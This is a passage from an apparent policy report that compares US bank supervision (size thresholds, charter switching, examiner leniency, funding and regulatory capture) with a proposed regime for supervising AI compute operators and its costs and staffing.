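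| IV | Other banks with $100 billion in assets |

Category IV banks are exempt from the standardised liquidity rules and do much less stress testing, according to Mondaq's *FRB Finalizes Framework for Applying Prudential Standards to Large Banks*. Assets are only one of the five indicators the OCC (2019) lists for categorising banks. Another is *short-term wholesale funding*, money borrowed from sources such as other financial firms, which may refuse to renew the loans in a crisis. A $150 billion bank with $80 billion of such funding belongs in Category III, alongside banks twice its size.

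Since late 2025, regulators have raised several other thresholds or proposed to do so:

- The OCC (2025) proposed raising the threshold for its heightened standards, which cover how large banks manage risk, from $50 billion to $700 billion. The number of banks covered would fall from 38 to eight, according to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026).
- In January 2026 the FDIC raised the size at which managers must formally assess a bank's financial reporting controls from $1 billion to $5 billion, as the National Law Review reports.
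- The OCC's *Community Bank Licensing Amendments* (2026) simplified licensing for qualifying banks with less than $30 billion.
- In June 2026 the FDIC proposed treating banks with up to $30 billion as small when it sets insurance premiums, instead of $10 billion. Its staff expect 76 institutions to move from large to small, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026).
- The FDIC also proposed raising the size at which a bank must help plan for its own failure from $50 billion to $100 billion, according to Dodd Frank Update (2026).

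Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants to update the Fed's fixed thresholds to reflect inflation and economic growth, then adjust them every five years. If the thresholds had grown with the economy, they would be 41.8 per cent higher and five banks would leave Category III, according to *Bowman's GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*. The $100 billion threshold would become about $142 billion. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that the Fed was still developing its proposal on 1 December 2026. *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill* (Williams, 2026) describes a similar effort in the Senate.

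### Why supervise big banks more closely?

One reason to match supervision to size is that a team of examiners costs about the same whether it prevents a $50 million loss or a $5 billion one. The other is that a big bank's failure can damage the rest of the financial system. Bowman wants supervision to reflect both a bank's own risks and the danger it poses to the system, according to Mondaq's *Vice Chair Bowman Talks Tailoring*.

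The two reasons can lead to different thresholds. Suppose a dedicated team costs $10 million a year and reduces a bank's annual chance of failure by 0.2 percentage points. If a failure costs 10 per cent of the bank's assets, the team pays for itself at any bank with more than $50 billion in assets. But a legislator who cared only about failures that could cause other banks to fail might set the threshold at $250 billion.

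The threshold should follow prices and wages over time if the aim is to keep the cost of compliance in proportion, and economic growth as well if the aim is to catch banks that are large relative to the economy.

Concern for the wider system can also justify a lower threshold, because several mid-sized banks can be dangerous together. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic, each with less than $250 billion in assets, failed in the spring of 2023. Silicon Valley Bank was still moving into a stricter tier when it failed. The government protected even the uninsured depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature because it feared runs on other banks.

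In March 2026 regulators proposed one stricter rule for this middle group. Banks with $100 billion to $700 billion would have to include most unrealised gains and losses on certain securities in their capital, with a five-year phase-in, according to Orrick (2026). The wider package would still cut Category III and IV banks' capital requirements by 5.2 per cent overall, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026).

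### What happens near a threshold

New York Community Bancorp shows how a threshold can affect a bank on either side of it. Before Congress raised the $50 billion threshold in 2018, the bank deliberately kept its average assets just below it. In 2023 it took over much of Signature Bank and passed $100 billion. In January 2024 it cut its dividend by about 70 per cent, partly to build up capital for the stricter tier, and its share price fell by more than a third in a day. It had also lost money on property loans, so the new tier was not the only cause. The bank, now called Flagstar, later shrank below $100 billion.

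Banks have long complained that fixed size thresholds catch firms they were never meant to cover. Jaret Seiberg, an analyst at TD Cowen, welcomed Bowman's plan because banks would no longer face stricter supervision just for growing with the economy, according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*.

The most systemically important banks must hold extra capital, which now rises in steps of 0.5 percentage points. The March proposals would reduce the steps to 0.1 points, which would reduce the incentive to stop growing. For a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, crossing a step would require $1 billion more capital instead of $5 billion.

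A compute authority could likewise phase in duties as an operator grows. It would also have to count machines that the operator leases or places in a subsidiary, or a neocloud could use these arrangements to stay below the threshold. The authority should measure size by the operator's peak capacity. Bank regulators often average a bank's size over four quarters so that a brief increase does not change its tier, but a customer might need a large cluster for only two months to train a dangerous model.

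### Four ways to measure a compute operator

Governments have used or proposed four measures of size for computing. Singapore's law uses revenue and megawatts, the November 2026 export rule uses total chip performance, and the reporting rule proposed in 2024 used the speed of a single connected cluster.

Different measures of size can produce very different results, as three hypothetical operators illustrate. The first is a general cloud company with mostly ordinary servers, plus 50,000 H100s divided among several sites. The second is a neocloud with 350,000 H100s spread over a dozen sites. The third is a neocloud with 100,000 newer chips, each 2.5 times as fast as an H100, all connected at one site.

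| Yardstick | General cloud | Dispersed neocloud | Single-site neocloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | **$8 billion** | $6.1 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Electrical capacity | 400 MW | **500 MW** | 200 MW |
| Total chip performance, in H100 equivalents | 50,000 | **350,000** | 250,000 |
| Largest connected cluster, in H100 equivalents | 10,000 | 30,000 | **250,000** |

Each measure ranks the three operators in a different order. The general cloud ranks first by revenue but last by both measures of its AI chips.

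Revenue is easy to audit, but it includes income from services unrelated to AI and would miss a developer that builds a huge cluster solely for its own use. An authority can meter megawatts, but the figure includes power used by ordinary servers and doesn't reflect how much work each chip does with its power.

Total chip performance is the best of the four measures for estimating how many copies of a finished model an operator could run at once, for example to carry out cyberattacks. The largest connected cluster is a better guide to the biggest model the operator could train. But developers can train a model across several sites if the links between them are good enough, so the authority would need something like the export rule's test of whether sites operate as a single pool.

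A compute authority should therefore set one threshold for an operator's total computing performance and another for its largest cluster, and put any operator that crosses either one in the stricter tier. Both neoclouds would probably qualify. The largest hyperscalers should qualify under almost any measure, so the choice of measure matters most for mid-sized companies.

### When a small operator is the riskier host

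A bank's assets give a rough idea of how much others could lose if it failed, but a compute operator's size mainly shows the largest job it could host. Supervisors can learn little from size about whether an operator would accept a dangerous customer.

Suppose a hyperscaler with 400,000 chips verifies every large customer, while a cloud company with 2,000 chips accepts anonymous payments. Training the most capable models would require the larger company's machines. But someone with a stolen or freely available model would need far fewer chips to run it, and would probably rent them from the smaller company, which wouldn't check who they were. If examiners visited only large operators, more such customers would have a reason to move to small ones.

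Small operators can also be dangerous as a group. If 30 of them bought identity checks from the same supplier, one flaw could let one criminal rent from all 30. An authority that looked only at each operator's size would miss this risk, just as bank supervisors who rely on a size threshold can miss several small banks that have made the same bad investment.

### Why a compute threshold would not last

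Bank thresholds become outdated slowly, as prices rise and the economy grows, and the usual remedy is to raise them. Compute thresholds would become outdated much faster, and it would not always be obvious whether to raise or lower them.

Suppose the authority sets its threshold at the performance of 50,000 H100s because that is enough to train a model with some dangerous ability. If better training methods halve the computing needed each year, then after four years a company could train a model with the same ability using the equivalent of 3,125 H100s, more than 90 per cent below the threshold. If new chips are by then four times as fast, the company would need fewer than 800 of them.

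Faster chips would also push harmless companies above the threshold. A company that replaced 15,000 H100s with the same number of chips four times as fast would have the equivalent of 60,000 H100s. The authority could raise the threshold to keep the number of supervised companies manageable, but it would then miss even more of the clusters capable of training the dangerous model.

Adjusting the figure for inflation every four years, as the FDIC proposes to do with its insurance threshold (Orrick, 2026), would not solve this problem. The threshold also should not fall automatically whenever training becomes cheaper, because an ability that was dangerous four years ago may be less dangerous once defenders have it too. Congress could define the danger it wants to prevent and have the authority review the figures every year, using tests of what current models can do.

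### Tiers based on customers and use

The authority could instead set the tier by risk, supervising an operator more closely if it rents to resellers, cannot identify the owners of its large tenants, or hosts models with dangerous abilities. This would catch the 2,000-chip company and not become outdated every time chips improved.

If tiers depended on what an operator's customers were doing, the authority would need to examine the operator before it knew which tier applied. Customers can also change quickly, and encryption may hide what they are doing. Operators could more easily dispute a judgment about their customers than a count of their chips, and a friendly examiner could put a risky company in a lenient tier. Size is a worse measure of danger, but it is easier to verify and gives companies and examiners more time to prepare.

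Bowman also sees a problem with relying on size alone. According to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026), she says growth can push a bank with a simple business into a tier designed for more complex banks, and she accepts that a bank's activities and risks could justify a different tier.

The 18-month examination cycle is a useful model for combining size and risk. A small bank is eligible for less frequent examinations, but poor management or weak capital disqualifies it. A compute authority could similarly use size to set the minimum level of supervision and use risk only to increase it. A small operator would lose its lighter supervision if it failed a random check of its customers, and could regain it after passing several more checks.

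Checking small operators need not take many staff. Two examiners spending a week at each of 300 small operators every year would amount to about 14 full-time staff, compared with 200 for teams of 20 at each of the ten largest operators.

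## Choosing a lenient supervisor

An American bank has some say in who supervises it. It can take its charter from the OCC or from a state, and it can switch later. This *dual banking system* dates from the National Bank Act of 1863. A state bank can also choose its federal examiner, which is the Federal Reserve if the bank joins the Federal Reserve System and the FDIC if it doesn't.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) reports that small banks tend to prefer state charters because they cost less and the regulator is easier to reach. Banks that operate in many states tend to prefer the OCC to a separate regulator in each state. Some banks have switched and later switched back. Chase Manhattan, for example, took a state charter in 1995, and its successor, JPMorgan Chase, returned to a national one in 2004.

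The OCC and state banking departments charge fees to the banks they supervise, so they lose income when a bank leaves. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not charge state banks for examinations.

Supporters of the dual system think this competition is healthy because banks can leave an arbitrary regulator and agencies have a reason to drop useless rules. State examiners may also know the local economy better. Critics think agencies compete by asking less of banks, as Arthur Burns, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned in 1974. Both sides would expect banks to move to the agency they find easier, so the number of moves can't show which side is right. It would help to know whether two agencies treat the same bank differently, and whether the easier one misses problems.

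### The same bank under two examiners

Comparing each agency's average ratings would be misleading, because a bank with something to hide may choose a lenient supervisor. Agarwal and his co-authors avoided this problem by studying state banks that state and federal examiners take turns examining on a fixed schedule. This arrangement resulted from a 1994 law meant to spare state banks from two examinations in the same year. A bank's health does not affect whose turn it is, so if federal examiners consistently give a bank worse ratings than the state examiners who come before and after them, the difference must come from the examiners.

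The economists studied examinations from 1996 to 2010 at banks that had a composite rating of 1 or 2 when the examiners arrived. Federal examiners made most of the downgrades, and state examiners made most of the upgrades:

| State-chartered banks | Federal share of downgrades | Federal share of upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Federal Reserve System | 73% | 35% |
| Other state banks | 60% | 46% |
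| All | 62% | 45% |

Assuming that federal and state examiners each carried out half the examinations, federal examiners downgraded banks about 1.6 times as often. They made 69 per cent of the downgrades to a 3 or worse, the level at which most of the consequences begin. The average change was small because most examinations did not change the rating. Ratings worsened by about 0.07 points after a first federal examination, then improved by about 0.05 points after the next state examination. The gap between federal and state examiners was widest for Management, probably because examiners have the most discretion over that score.

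Banks also held more capital, admitted to more bad loans and reported lower profits after federal examinations, but their lending grew at the same rate. Some began adjusting their accounts in the six months before federal examiners were due, so the ratings may understate the true gap in strictness.

These results could mean either that federal examiners were too harsh or that state examiners were too soft, so Agarwal and colleagues compared the gap with what happened to the banks. States with a wider gap had more bank failures, and their banks had repaid less of their bailout money from the financial crisis. At individual banks, a later composite rating of 4 or 5 was about 40 per cent more likely when the gap was one standard deviation wider.

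The economists accept that this evidence is correlational. A weak local economy could make state examiners lenient and also cause banks to fail. A rating of 4 or 5 is an examiner's judgment, so it is not an independent measure of a bank's health. In the article published a year later, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) say only that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

The local economy was also the strongest explanation for leniency. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap was about 50 per cent wider, which suggests that state examiners hesitated to be strict when jobs were at risk. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard. The first version of the study, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), attributed some of the variation between states to regulatory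 capture. The 2013 version found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the idea that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job, and it found that examiners in lenient states were less likely to move into finance.

The study excludes the effect of banks choosing their supervisors, so it measures how much a bank could gain from a lenient supervisor but not how many banks switch to get one. The economists also found that more banks opened in, or moved to, states with more lenient examiners, but those states may have attracted banks for other reasons.

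### Countrywide finds a new regulator

Countrywide Financial was one of America's largest mortgage lenders. In 2006 the OCC supervised its bank and the Federal Reserve supervised the parent company. That November, Countrywide confirmed plans to convert the bank into a *thrift*, a savings institution that specialises in home loans. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) would then oversee both the bank and its parent. American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006) reports that $88.9 billion of assets would move to the new charter.

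The conversion took just under three months. Countrywide applied on 6 December, and the Office of Thrift Supervision's *OTS Approves Countrywide Application* (2007) announced the approval on 5 March. The agency had consulted the OCC and the Federal Reserve, and attached many conditions.

The official inquiry into the financial crisis, which Agarwal and his co-authors cite, found that Countrywide moved to the OTS because the OCC was examining its property appraisals more closely and the Federal Reserve disliked its *option ARMs*, mortgages that let borrowers pay less than the interest due, so that their debt grew. The OTS also required less capital, according to a Financial Week article relayed by HousingWire. Countrywide's chairman, Angelo Mozilo, said that the new charter matched the company's supervision to its strategy, National Mortgage News reported. A mortgage lender could reasonably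 prefer one specialist supervisor to two general ones.

The OTS had its own reasons to welcome Countrywide. It was funded by fees from the companies it regulated and competed with other agencies for the largest of them, as UPI (2008) reported in its summary of a Washington Post investigation. According to ProPublica, the agency called the banks it oversaw "customers". *Neglect and Inaction*, a report by the campaign group Center for Responsible Lending, accuses both the OTS and the OCC of avoiding actions that might drive a fee-paying bank to another regulator.

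Bank of America bought the struggling Countrywide in 2008. By November of that year the government had seized three of the largest institutions under the OTS, including Washington Mutual. House prices had already peaked when the OTS began supervising Countrywide, so the company must have made many of its bad loans under its previous supervisors. The case is good evidence that a big lender will change supervisors to escape criticism, but we can learn little from it about how much damage the change did.

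### Limits on switching

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the lenient OTS, and the OCC took over the federal thrifts the following year. Many thrifts then looked into changing charter because they feared tougher examinations under the OCC, according to the consultancy FedFin.

Section 612 of the same act makes it harder for a bank to escape a supervisor that has already taken action. A bank generally cannot switch between state and federal charters while it is under a formal enforcement order, or under a private agreement about a significant problem. According to the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Interagency Statement on Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2012), the switch is allowed if the new federal supervisor sends the old one a plan to fix the problem and agrees to carry it out, and the old supervisor does not object within 30 days. The agencies expect such exceptions to be rare.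 A bank that switches keeps its existing rating and any unfinished corrections.

The ban does not apply to a state bank that joins or leaves the Federal Reserve System, and a matter requiring attention is not enough to trigger it. If the bank's current agency expects to issue an order soon, it only has to warn the new agency. Section 612 might not have stopped Countrywide, which seems to have left while its supervisors were still asking awkward questions.

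A 2026 FDIC proposal would change what a bank gains from its choice of home state. If a state's law does not apply to national banks, state banks chartered elsewhere would generally be exempt too and would follow their home state's law instead. Hare and colleagues note that this could affect banks that offer products online, because they would not need a local branch to benefit. A bank chartered in Utah could lend to New Yorkers without following some of New York's rules, although the proposal would not affect the interest rates it may charge. Comments closed on 23 November, and the FDIC does not appear to have adopted the rule yet.

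The change would help state charters compete with national ones, which already free banks from some state laws. It would also give banks more reason to look for the state with the easiest rules.

### Three ways to avoid a compute examiner

*Regulatory arbitrage* means arranging a business so that it falls under easier rules. Compute operators and their customers could do this in three ways, and the third has no close equivalent in switching a bank charter.

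An operator could choose among regulators within the United States. If Virginia examined large clusters and Texas did not, a neocloud could build its next site in Texas. State AI laws already differ. California requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, while the Texas law mainly bans certain harmful uses. These laws apply to the companies that develop or use AI, so a developer in California would not escape California's law by renting chips in Texas. A state licence for data centres would be easier to avoid because it would depend on where the chips are.

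An operator could also build abroad or move its chips there. Several governments, including Malaysia's, want the investment. But foreign hosts are not always more lenient, as Singapore's new licences show. A new site takes years to build, so an authority would usually have some warning.

A customer could instead leave the chips in place and send the work to a foreign cluster. A two-terabyte model would cross a 10-gigabit connection in about half an hour, and 100 terabytes of training data would take less than a day. The American operator would see only that the customer had stopped renting, which happens for many innocent reasons.

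No published proposal appears to test the remedies used in banking against all three, so the assessments below come from analysis.

| Remedy | Choosing among American regulators | Moving a site abroad | Sending work abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| One federal charter | Strong | Little effect | Little effect |
| Ban on switching under investigation | Strong | Can delay the move | Weak |
| Conditions on chip exports | No effect | Strong for new American chips | Partial |
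| Basel-style recognition | Unnecessary with one federal charter | Strong if the host takes part | Partial |

### Federal charters and bans on leaving

A single federal charter would work only if no state licence could replace it. Congress could let states add stricter rules but bar them from exempting anyone from federal examination. This would remove any benefits of competition between regulators. Operators facing a slow or unreasonable authority would have nowhere else to go, and if the authority became too friendly with the industry, there would be no stricter agency to expose it.

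A ban on switching would need a broader trigger than section 612 has. If examiners found that an operator could not disconnect customers at night, the operator could start moving chips to another country before the authority had finished drafting an order. The law could require the authority's consent to move chips or large customers once examiners had issued a serious written finding. As with banks, the authority could allow the move if the new site came with a plan to fix the problem.

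This would not stop a customer from switching operators. If one operator disconnected a customer for suspicious behaviour, the customer could sign up with another the same afternoon. Banking's rule that a rating follows the bank suggests a partial answer. Operators could report such disconnections to the authority, which would warn other operators when the same customer applied. The customer would need a way to contest the report, since an innocent company could otherwise lose access to every large cluster.

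### Chip exports as leverage

American export controls can reach foreign sites because their operators want American chips. But in several countries the November 2026 rule exempts American companies, the ones most likely to be avoiding an American examiner. The government could limit the exemption to companies that accept the same examinations abroad as at home. This condition would do little about chips already installed, and would matter less as other countries made better chips of their own.

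Export conditions can also cover some work that customers send abroad. But the November rule's customer checks mainly concern China and a few other countries, so they would not normally flag an American company that rented a cluster in Brazil to avoid an examiner in Texas. If Congress also supervised developers, it could require them to report every large training run, wherever it took place. That would reveal the runs of companies that obey the law, but a customer willing to lie about its identity probably would not report its runs either.

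### What a Basel Committee for computing could do

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. It began in 1974, after the failure of a German bank caused losses in other countries. The committee cannot make law, but its members agree on minimum standards, such as how much capital a bank should hold, and each member is expected to apply them at home. After BCCI collapsed, the committee said a country could restrict a foreign bank if the bank's home supervisor did not meet minimum standards.

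Governments could agree on similar standards for large clusters. Each would examine the sites in its territory, accept the others' results and share information about large customers. An operator with sites in three countries would then avoid three examinations of the same security team, and a customer that split its work among those countries would be easier to notice.

Basel members have leverage because international banks want offices in New York and London. But the operator of a cluster in a country outside a compute agreement could serve American customers over a cable without opening an American office. The compute agreement would therefore need another incentive, such as giving members easier access to advanced chips.

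Even under common standards, some examiners could be more lenient than others. State and federal bank examiners use the same rating system on the same banks and reach different conclusions. A government that had spent years attracting data centres would have good reason to go easy on them, as state bank examiners did when unemployment was high. Agarwal and his co-authors recommend that Europe's banking system include tripwires that let a more distant supervisor step in, especially at large banks and in hard times.

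A compute agreement could do the same by sending examiners from other member countries to the largest clusters. These examiners should join every examination there rather than take turns with local staff. Taking turns would be cheaper, but the American evidence suggests that it would make supervision more lenient. When state banks moved from joint to alternating examinations in the 1990s, their ratings improved compared with similar federally chartered institutions, while they held slightly less capital and reported fewer bad loans.

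## Paying for, staffing and keeping examiners independent

Each of the three federal banking agencies raises its own money rather than depending on Congress for an annual budget. The source of that money affects who can put pressure on the agency's examiners.

### Where the money comes from

| Source of money | Who uses it | Effect on independence |
|---|---|---|
| Fees on supervised firms | OCC | Congress cannot cut the budget each year, but the agency loses income when a bank leaves |
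| Insurance premiums | FDIC | Insured banks pay whichever agency examines them, so leniency attracts no extra income |
| Income from the agency's own investments | Federal Reserve | Neither Congress nor the banks can easily withhold the money |
| Annual appropriations | Many other federal agencies | Firms do not pay the agency directly, but can lobby Congress to cut its budget |

Tarullo suggests that self-funding helps keep supervision strict after memories of the last crisis fade. In January 2006 the banking agencies proposed guidance to restrain risky lending on commercial property. Members of Congress from both parties complained that the guidance would hurt economic growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many after heavy losses on such loans. If the agencies had relied on Congress for funding, those members could also have threatened to cut their budgets. A compute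 authority could expect similar complaints from members whose districts wanted data centres.

Fees create a different risk. The Government Accountability Office's 2019 review of the OCC, *Large Bank Supervision*, lists fee funding among the factors that can encourage *capture*, in which a supervisor comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. The risk is greater when a few firms pay most of the fees, as it was for the Office of Thrift Supervision, which relied on fees from Washington Mutual. A compute authority would have very few large operators to charge. It could not fund itself as the other two agencies do, because it would have no insurance fund or large investments.

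Self-funding also does not protect examiners from their own agency's leaders. In February 2025 President Trump issued an executive order claiming control over the work of independent regulators, including the banking agencies. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down the rule that protected the heads of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause. Tarullo expects the reasoning to apply to the OCC and the FDIC, though probably not to the Federal Reserve. Congress might therefore be able to give a compute authority its own income but not to stop the president from dismissing its leader at will.

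### Fewer examiners for larger banks

The number of supervisors has grown much more slowly than the assets of the largest banks. Tarullo estimates that the OCC had about 27 per cent more examiners in 2024 than in 1999, and that the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew from 2,448 in 2001 to about 3,700 in 2022. Between 1999 and 2024, the combined assets of the five largest bank groups rose from $2.3 trillion to $13.2 trillion, more than tripling after inflation. Mergers left fewer banks to examine, but Tarullo thinks this offset only a small part of the extra work.

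Applied to 3,700 people, the Federal Reserve's planned 30 per cent cut would leave about 2,600 and undo most of the Fed's increase. The OCC was also losing jobs in 2025 while a new law on stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a steady value) added to its work. The FDIC had about 5,137 employees in all, including those who handle failed banks, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026). The smaller agencies might still cover the main risks if, as their leaders argue, examiners had been spending too much time on paperwork. But Tarullo says many experienced supervisors have left, and it takes years to replace their experience.

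A bank examination can occupy up to a dozen people for six to twelve weeks, according to a 2025 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre by Michael Hsu, who ran the OCC from 2021 to 2025. An examination that takes a dozen people twelve weeks uses about three person-years of work. A team of 20 could complete about six of these a year if it did nothing else.

New recruits cannot do this work immediately. Examiners traditionally learned by checking loans at small banks, but Tarullo says this is no longer very relevant training for supervising a large bank with complex trading businesses. A compute authority would also lack a small, simple version of a hyperscaler to train people on.

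### Jobs, money and a shared outlook

*Material capture* happens when examiners go easy on a firm in return for money or the hope of a job. In *cultural capture*, they come to share the firm's outlook without being offered anything, often after years of working with its staff.

Many examiners find jobs in banking. From 2015 to 2017, 610 people left the OCC for reasons other than retirement, and 86 reported that they were going to a bank, savings institution or holding company. Fifty-nine of them had heard about the job through personal connections or from bank officials who approached them. When a departing examiner joins a bank that they recently examined, a colleague is supposed to check their work for signs of favouritism. GAO found that one of 16 such reviews led to a referral to the Treasury's inspector general.

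These figures show that banks have opportunities to influence examiners, but not that examiners changed their findings to get a job. Tarullo doubts that many do, because a bank has good reason to hire the most rigorous examiner it can find. He cites Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), who concluded that banks hire supervisors mainly for their expertise, especially when enforcement becomes stricter. The research on state examiners also supports this conclusion.

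More direct testimony about cultural capture comes from a review of the New York Fed after the 2008 crisis. The bank's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what had gone wrong. Beim's 2009 report described "excessive deference" to banks, which made supervisors slower to look for problems and less forceful in following them up. PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) reports that one supervisor told Beim they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Senior officials asked him to remove the remark, and he refused.

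The remark is one person's impression, and the report relied on interviews. According to CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014), some of the people Beim interviewed blamed the deference on supervisors' lack of seniority, training, experience and confidence. Examiners who cannot follow a bank's explanation may accept it to avoid looking ignorant. Better training might help them, but a stricter ban on examiners taking bank jobs would not.

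Tarullo adds an explanation based on incentives inside the agency. An examiner's promotion depends on their superiors, who set priorities and decide whether to support a penalty. If the examiner pursues a problem outside those priorities and the superiors reject it, the examiner loses standing at once. If the examiner leaves the problem alone, the bank will probably not fail for years, if ever. Working through the official checklist is therefore safer for the examiner. The result can look like capture, but it could happen even in an agency that had no contact with bankers.

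### What the auditors found

In 2019 GAO found that the OCC did not require examiners to record the internal discussions behind important decisions, and required them to delete drafts of key documents. If a manager weakened a finding before it reached the bank, a later reviewer might not be able to tell. The OCC also had no policy of checking for conflicts of interest when it assigned examiners to a bank, and relied on examiners to disclose their own. The Federal Reserve already had software that warned examination schedulers of conflicts.

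GAO made nine recommendations. The OCC agreed with one, disagreed with five and took no position on the other three, but it has since implemented seven. Examiners must now record why a proposed matter requiring attention did not reach the final letter. The two recommendations GAO still lists as open are to check for conflicts when assigning staff and to track the informal suggestions that examiners make to banks.

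The FDIC rotates the examiners in charge of large banks, but not certain case managers, the officials who oversee a bank between examinations. The Federal Reserve and the OCC require rotation, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. GAO recommended in 2024 that the FDIC rotate these case managers too, but GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to the FDIC's chairman, says that the agency had not done so by June. The official who handled a bank's insurance application could therefore oversee that bank for many years.

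### Do the remedies work?

There is little direct evidence that any remedy for capture works, because captured examiners do not report themselves and agencies usually adopt several remedies at once.

Rotation limits how long an examiner can build ties with a firm. The OCC moves the examiner in charge of a large bank every five years and other team leaders every ten. In 2019 a team leader could satisfy the rule by moving to another subject at the same bank for another ten years. Rotation also loses some of the knowledge examiners have built up about a firm. If a compute authority moved each examiner every five years and lost half a year's work per move, it would lose 10 per cent of its examiners' working time. It could reduce the loss by rotating only the leaders and staggering their moves.

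**Cooling-off periods** delay examiners' moves into industry. A senior examiner who led a bank's supervision for two or more months of their final year at the agency generally cannot accept pay from that bank for a year after leaving, though the ban does not stop them from joining a different bank. An agency also needs to know where its former staff go, and the FDIC did not collect this information in 2020, according to Reg Report's *Report outlines risks of ‘regulatory capture’ related to documentation of bank examiners’ findings* (2020). A compute authority could not make the ban much wider without losing recruits, because only a few companies employ people with the right skills.

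**Moving examiners out of the firm's offices** should weaken their social ties to its staff. The OCC planned to do this at large banks, but Comptroller Joseph Otting cancelled the plan as impractical, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*. Tarullo cites Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), who found that on-site examination made supervision more effective. Working off-site may therefore protect examiners' independence but make them worse at finding problems.

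Horizontal examinations, which review the same issue at several banks, make it easier to spot an examination team that has become too sympathetic to the bank it supervises. Since April 2026, Federal Reserve supervisors have needed specific approval for each one. Tarullo accepts that examiners sometimes used these reviews to impose identical procedures on every bank, but thinks the new restriction may go too far.

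**Outside challenge** means having people who do not work with the firm question the examiners' conclusions. The OCC commissioned a review by foreign experts in 2013 and lets examiners appeal to an ombudsman when they disagree with their team leader. When a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, the supervisor's inspector general must investigate what went wrong. A compute authority would need a different trigger, such as a serious cyberattack from a licensed cluster, because misuse would not normally bankrupt the operator.

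In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only where no other approach would work and the goal justifies giving officials so much discretion. For compute operators, this argument supports fixed rules for whatever examiners can measure, such as how long an operator takes to disconnect a customer. Examiners would then make fewer decisions that a company could influence.

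### What a compute supervisor would cost

An authority that assigned 20 examiners to each of ten large operators would need 200 examiners. At $400,000 a year each, including salary, benefits, travel and office space, the basic cost would be $80 million a year.

Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year. The examiners would cost about 0.01 per cent of that sum. Adding the 14 staff needed to visit 300 small operators would raise the cost to about $86 million. Even if lawyers, managers, computers and testing equipment doubled the cost, it would be about 0.02 per cent of the planned investment.

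The cost would be more noticeable for a neocloud. A company that rents out 40,000 chips at $2 an hour earns about $700 million a year, so $8 million for its own team of examiners would be just over 1 per cent of its revenue. A levy based on computing power would shift most of the cost to the hyperscalers, but a hyperscaler with 30 per cent of the supervised computing power would then pay 30 per cent of the authority's budget. Congress should therefore fix the formula in law and let the authority keep a reserve of perhaps one year's costs, so that it could afford to lose its largest payer.

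### Why people are harder to find than money

The authority would need people who understand data centre security, cloud networks and AI training and can question a chief executive. The companies it supervised would want to hire the same people. Congress lets the banking agencies pay more than the standard civil service scale, and a compute authority would need at least that freedom. Even so, Tarullo notes that the best bank supervisors could earn much more at the firms they oversee.

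A rich operator could legally weaken its supervisor by hiring away the examiners assigned to it. Hiring all 20 at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, and the authority would have to replace them with people who did not know the company. A cooling-off period before examiners could join the operator would slow this down, as would a bonus for those who completed a five-year assignment.

The main groups of AI specialists in the American and British governments are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute. Neither appears to publish how many of its staff could examine a data centre. Both concentrate on testing AI models and related research, so even a large staff might lack the right skills. Moving their experts to a new authority would also leave fewer people to test models.

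The authority could begin with three operators and 60 examiners, then add operators as it trained more examiners. It could pair cloud security engineers with former bank or nuclear examiners, who know how to press a company for answers. Starting small would leave most operators unexamined for several years, but if the authority started with 200 inexperienced examiners, they might accept explanations they did not understand.

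### Could AI do some of the examining?

Tarullo thinks AI may be the best hope for fixing bank supervision, although he calls the idea speculative. He imagines a system that reads banks' financial data, their communications and examiners' confidential findings, and flags unusual patterns. Examiners would investigate each flag and record what they decided, and their superiors would record whether they agreed.

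This could ease the staff shortage, because software can read far more than a team of 20. It could also help with the career problem that Tarullo describes, where an examiner may hesitate to raise an unpopular concern for fear of losing a promotion. Software can flag the concern without an examiner taking that risk, and a manager who dismisses a written flag knows that an investigator may later ask why. Hsu would also use automated monitoring for checklists and document requirements, and save full examinations for more serious risks.

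Better detection does not ensure that anyone will act. The Federal Reserve already had a model that pointed to a possible liquidity problem at Silicon Valley Bank, and nobody followed up. OpenAI's staff likewise let a hacking evaluation continue after a monitoring alert in June 2026. The written record of decisions may therefore be the most valuable part of Tarullo's proposal, and an agency could adopt it without AI.

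Tarullo expects the system to learn which warning signs came before trouble at banks, but a compute authority would have few known cases of serious misuse at computing clusters for it to learn from. The authority might also have to buy its AI from a company it supervises, or run the system on that company's chips. It should keep confidential findings on machines that no supervised company controls, and test the software by planting known faults in old incident logs and counting how many the software finds.

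## Banks that failed under continuous supervision

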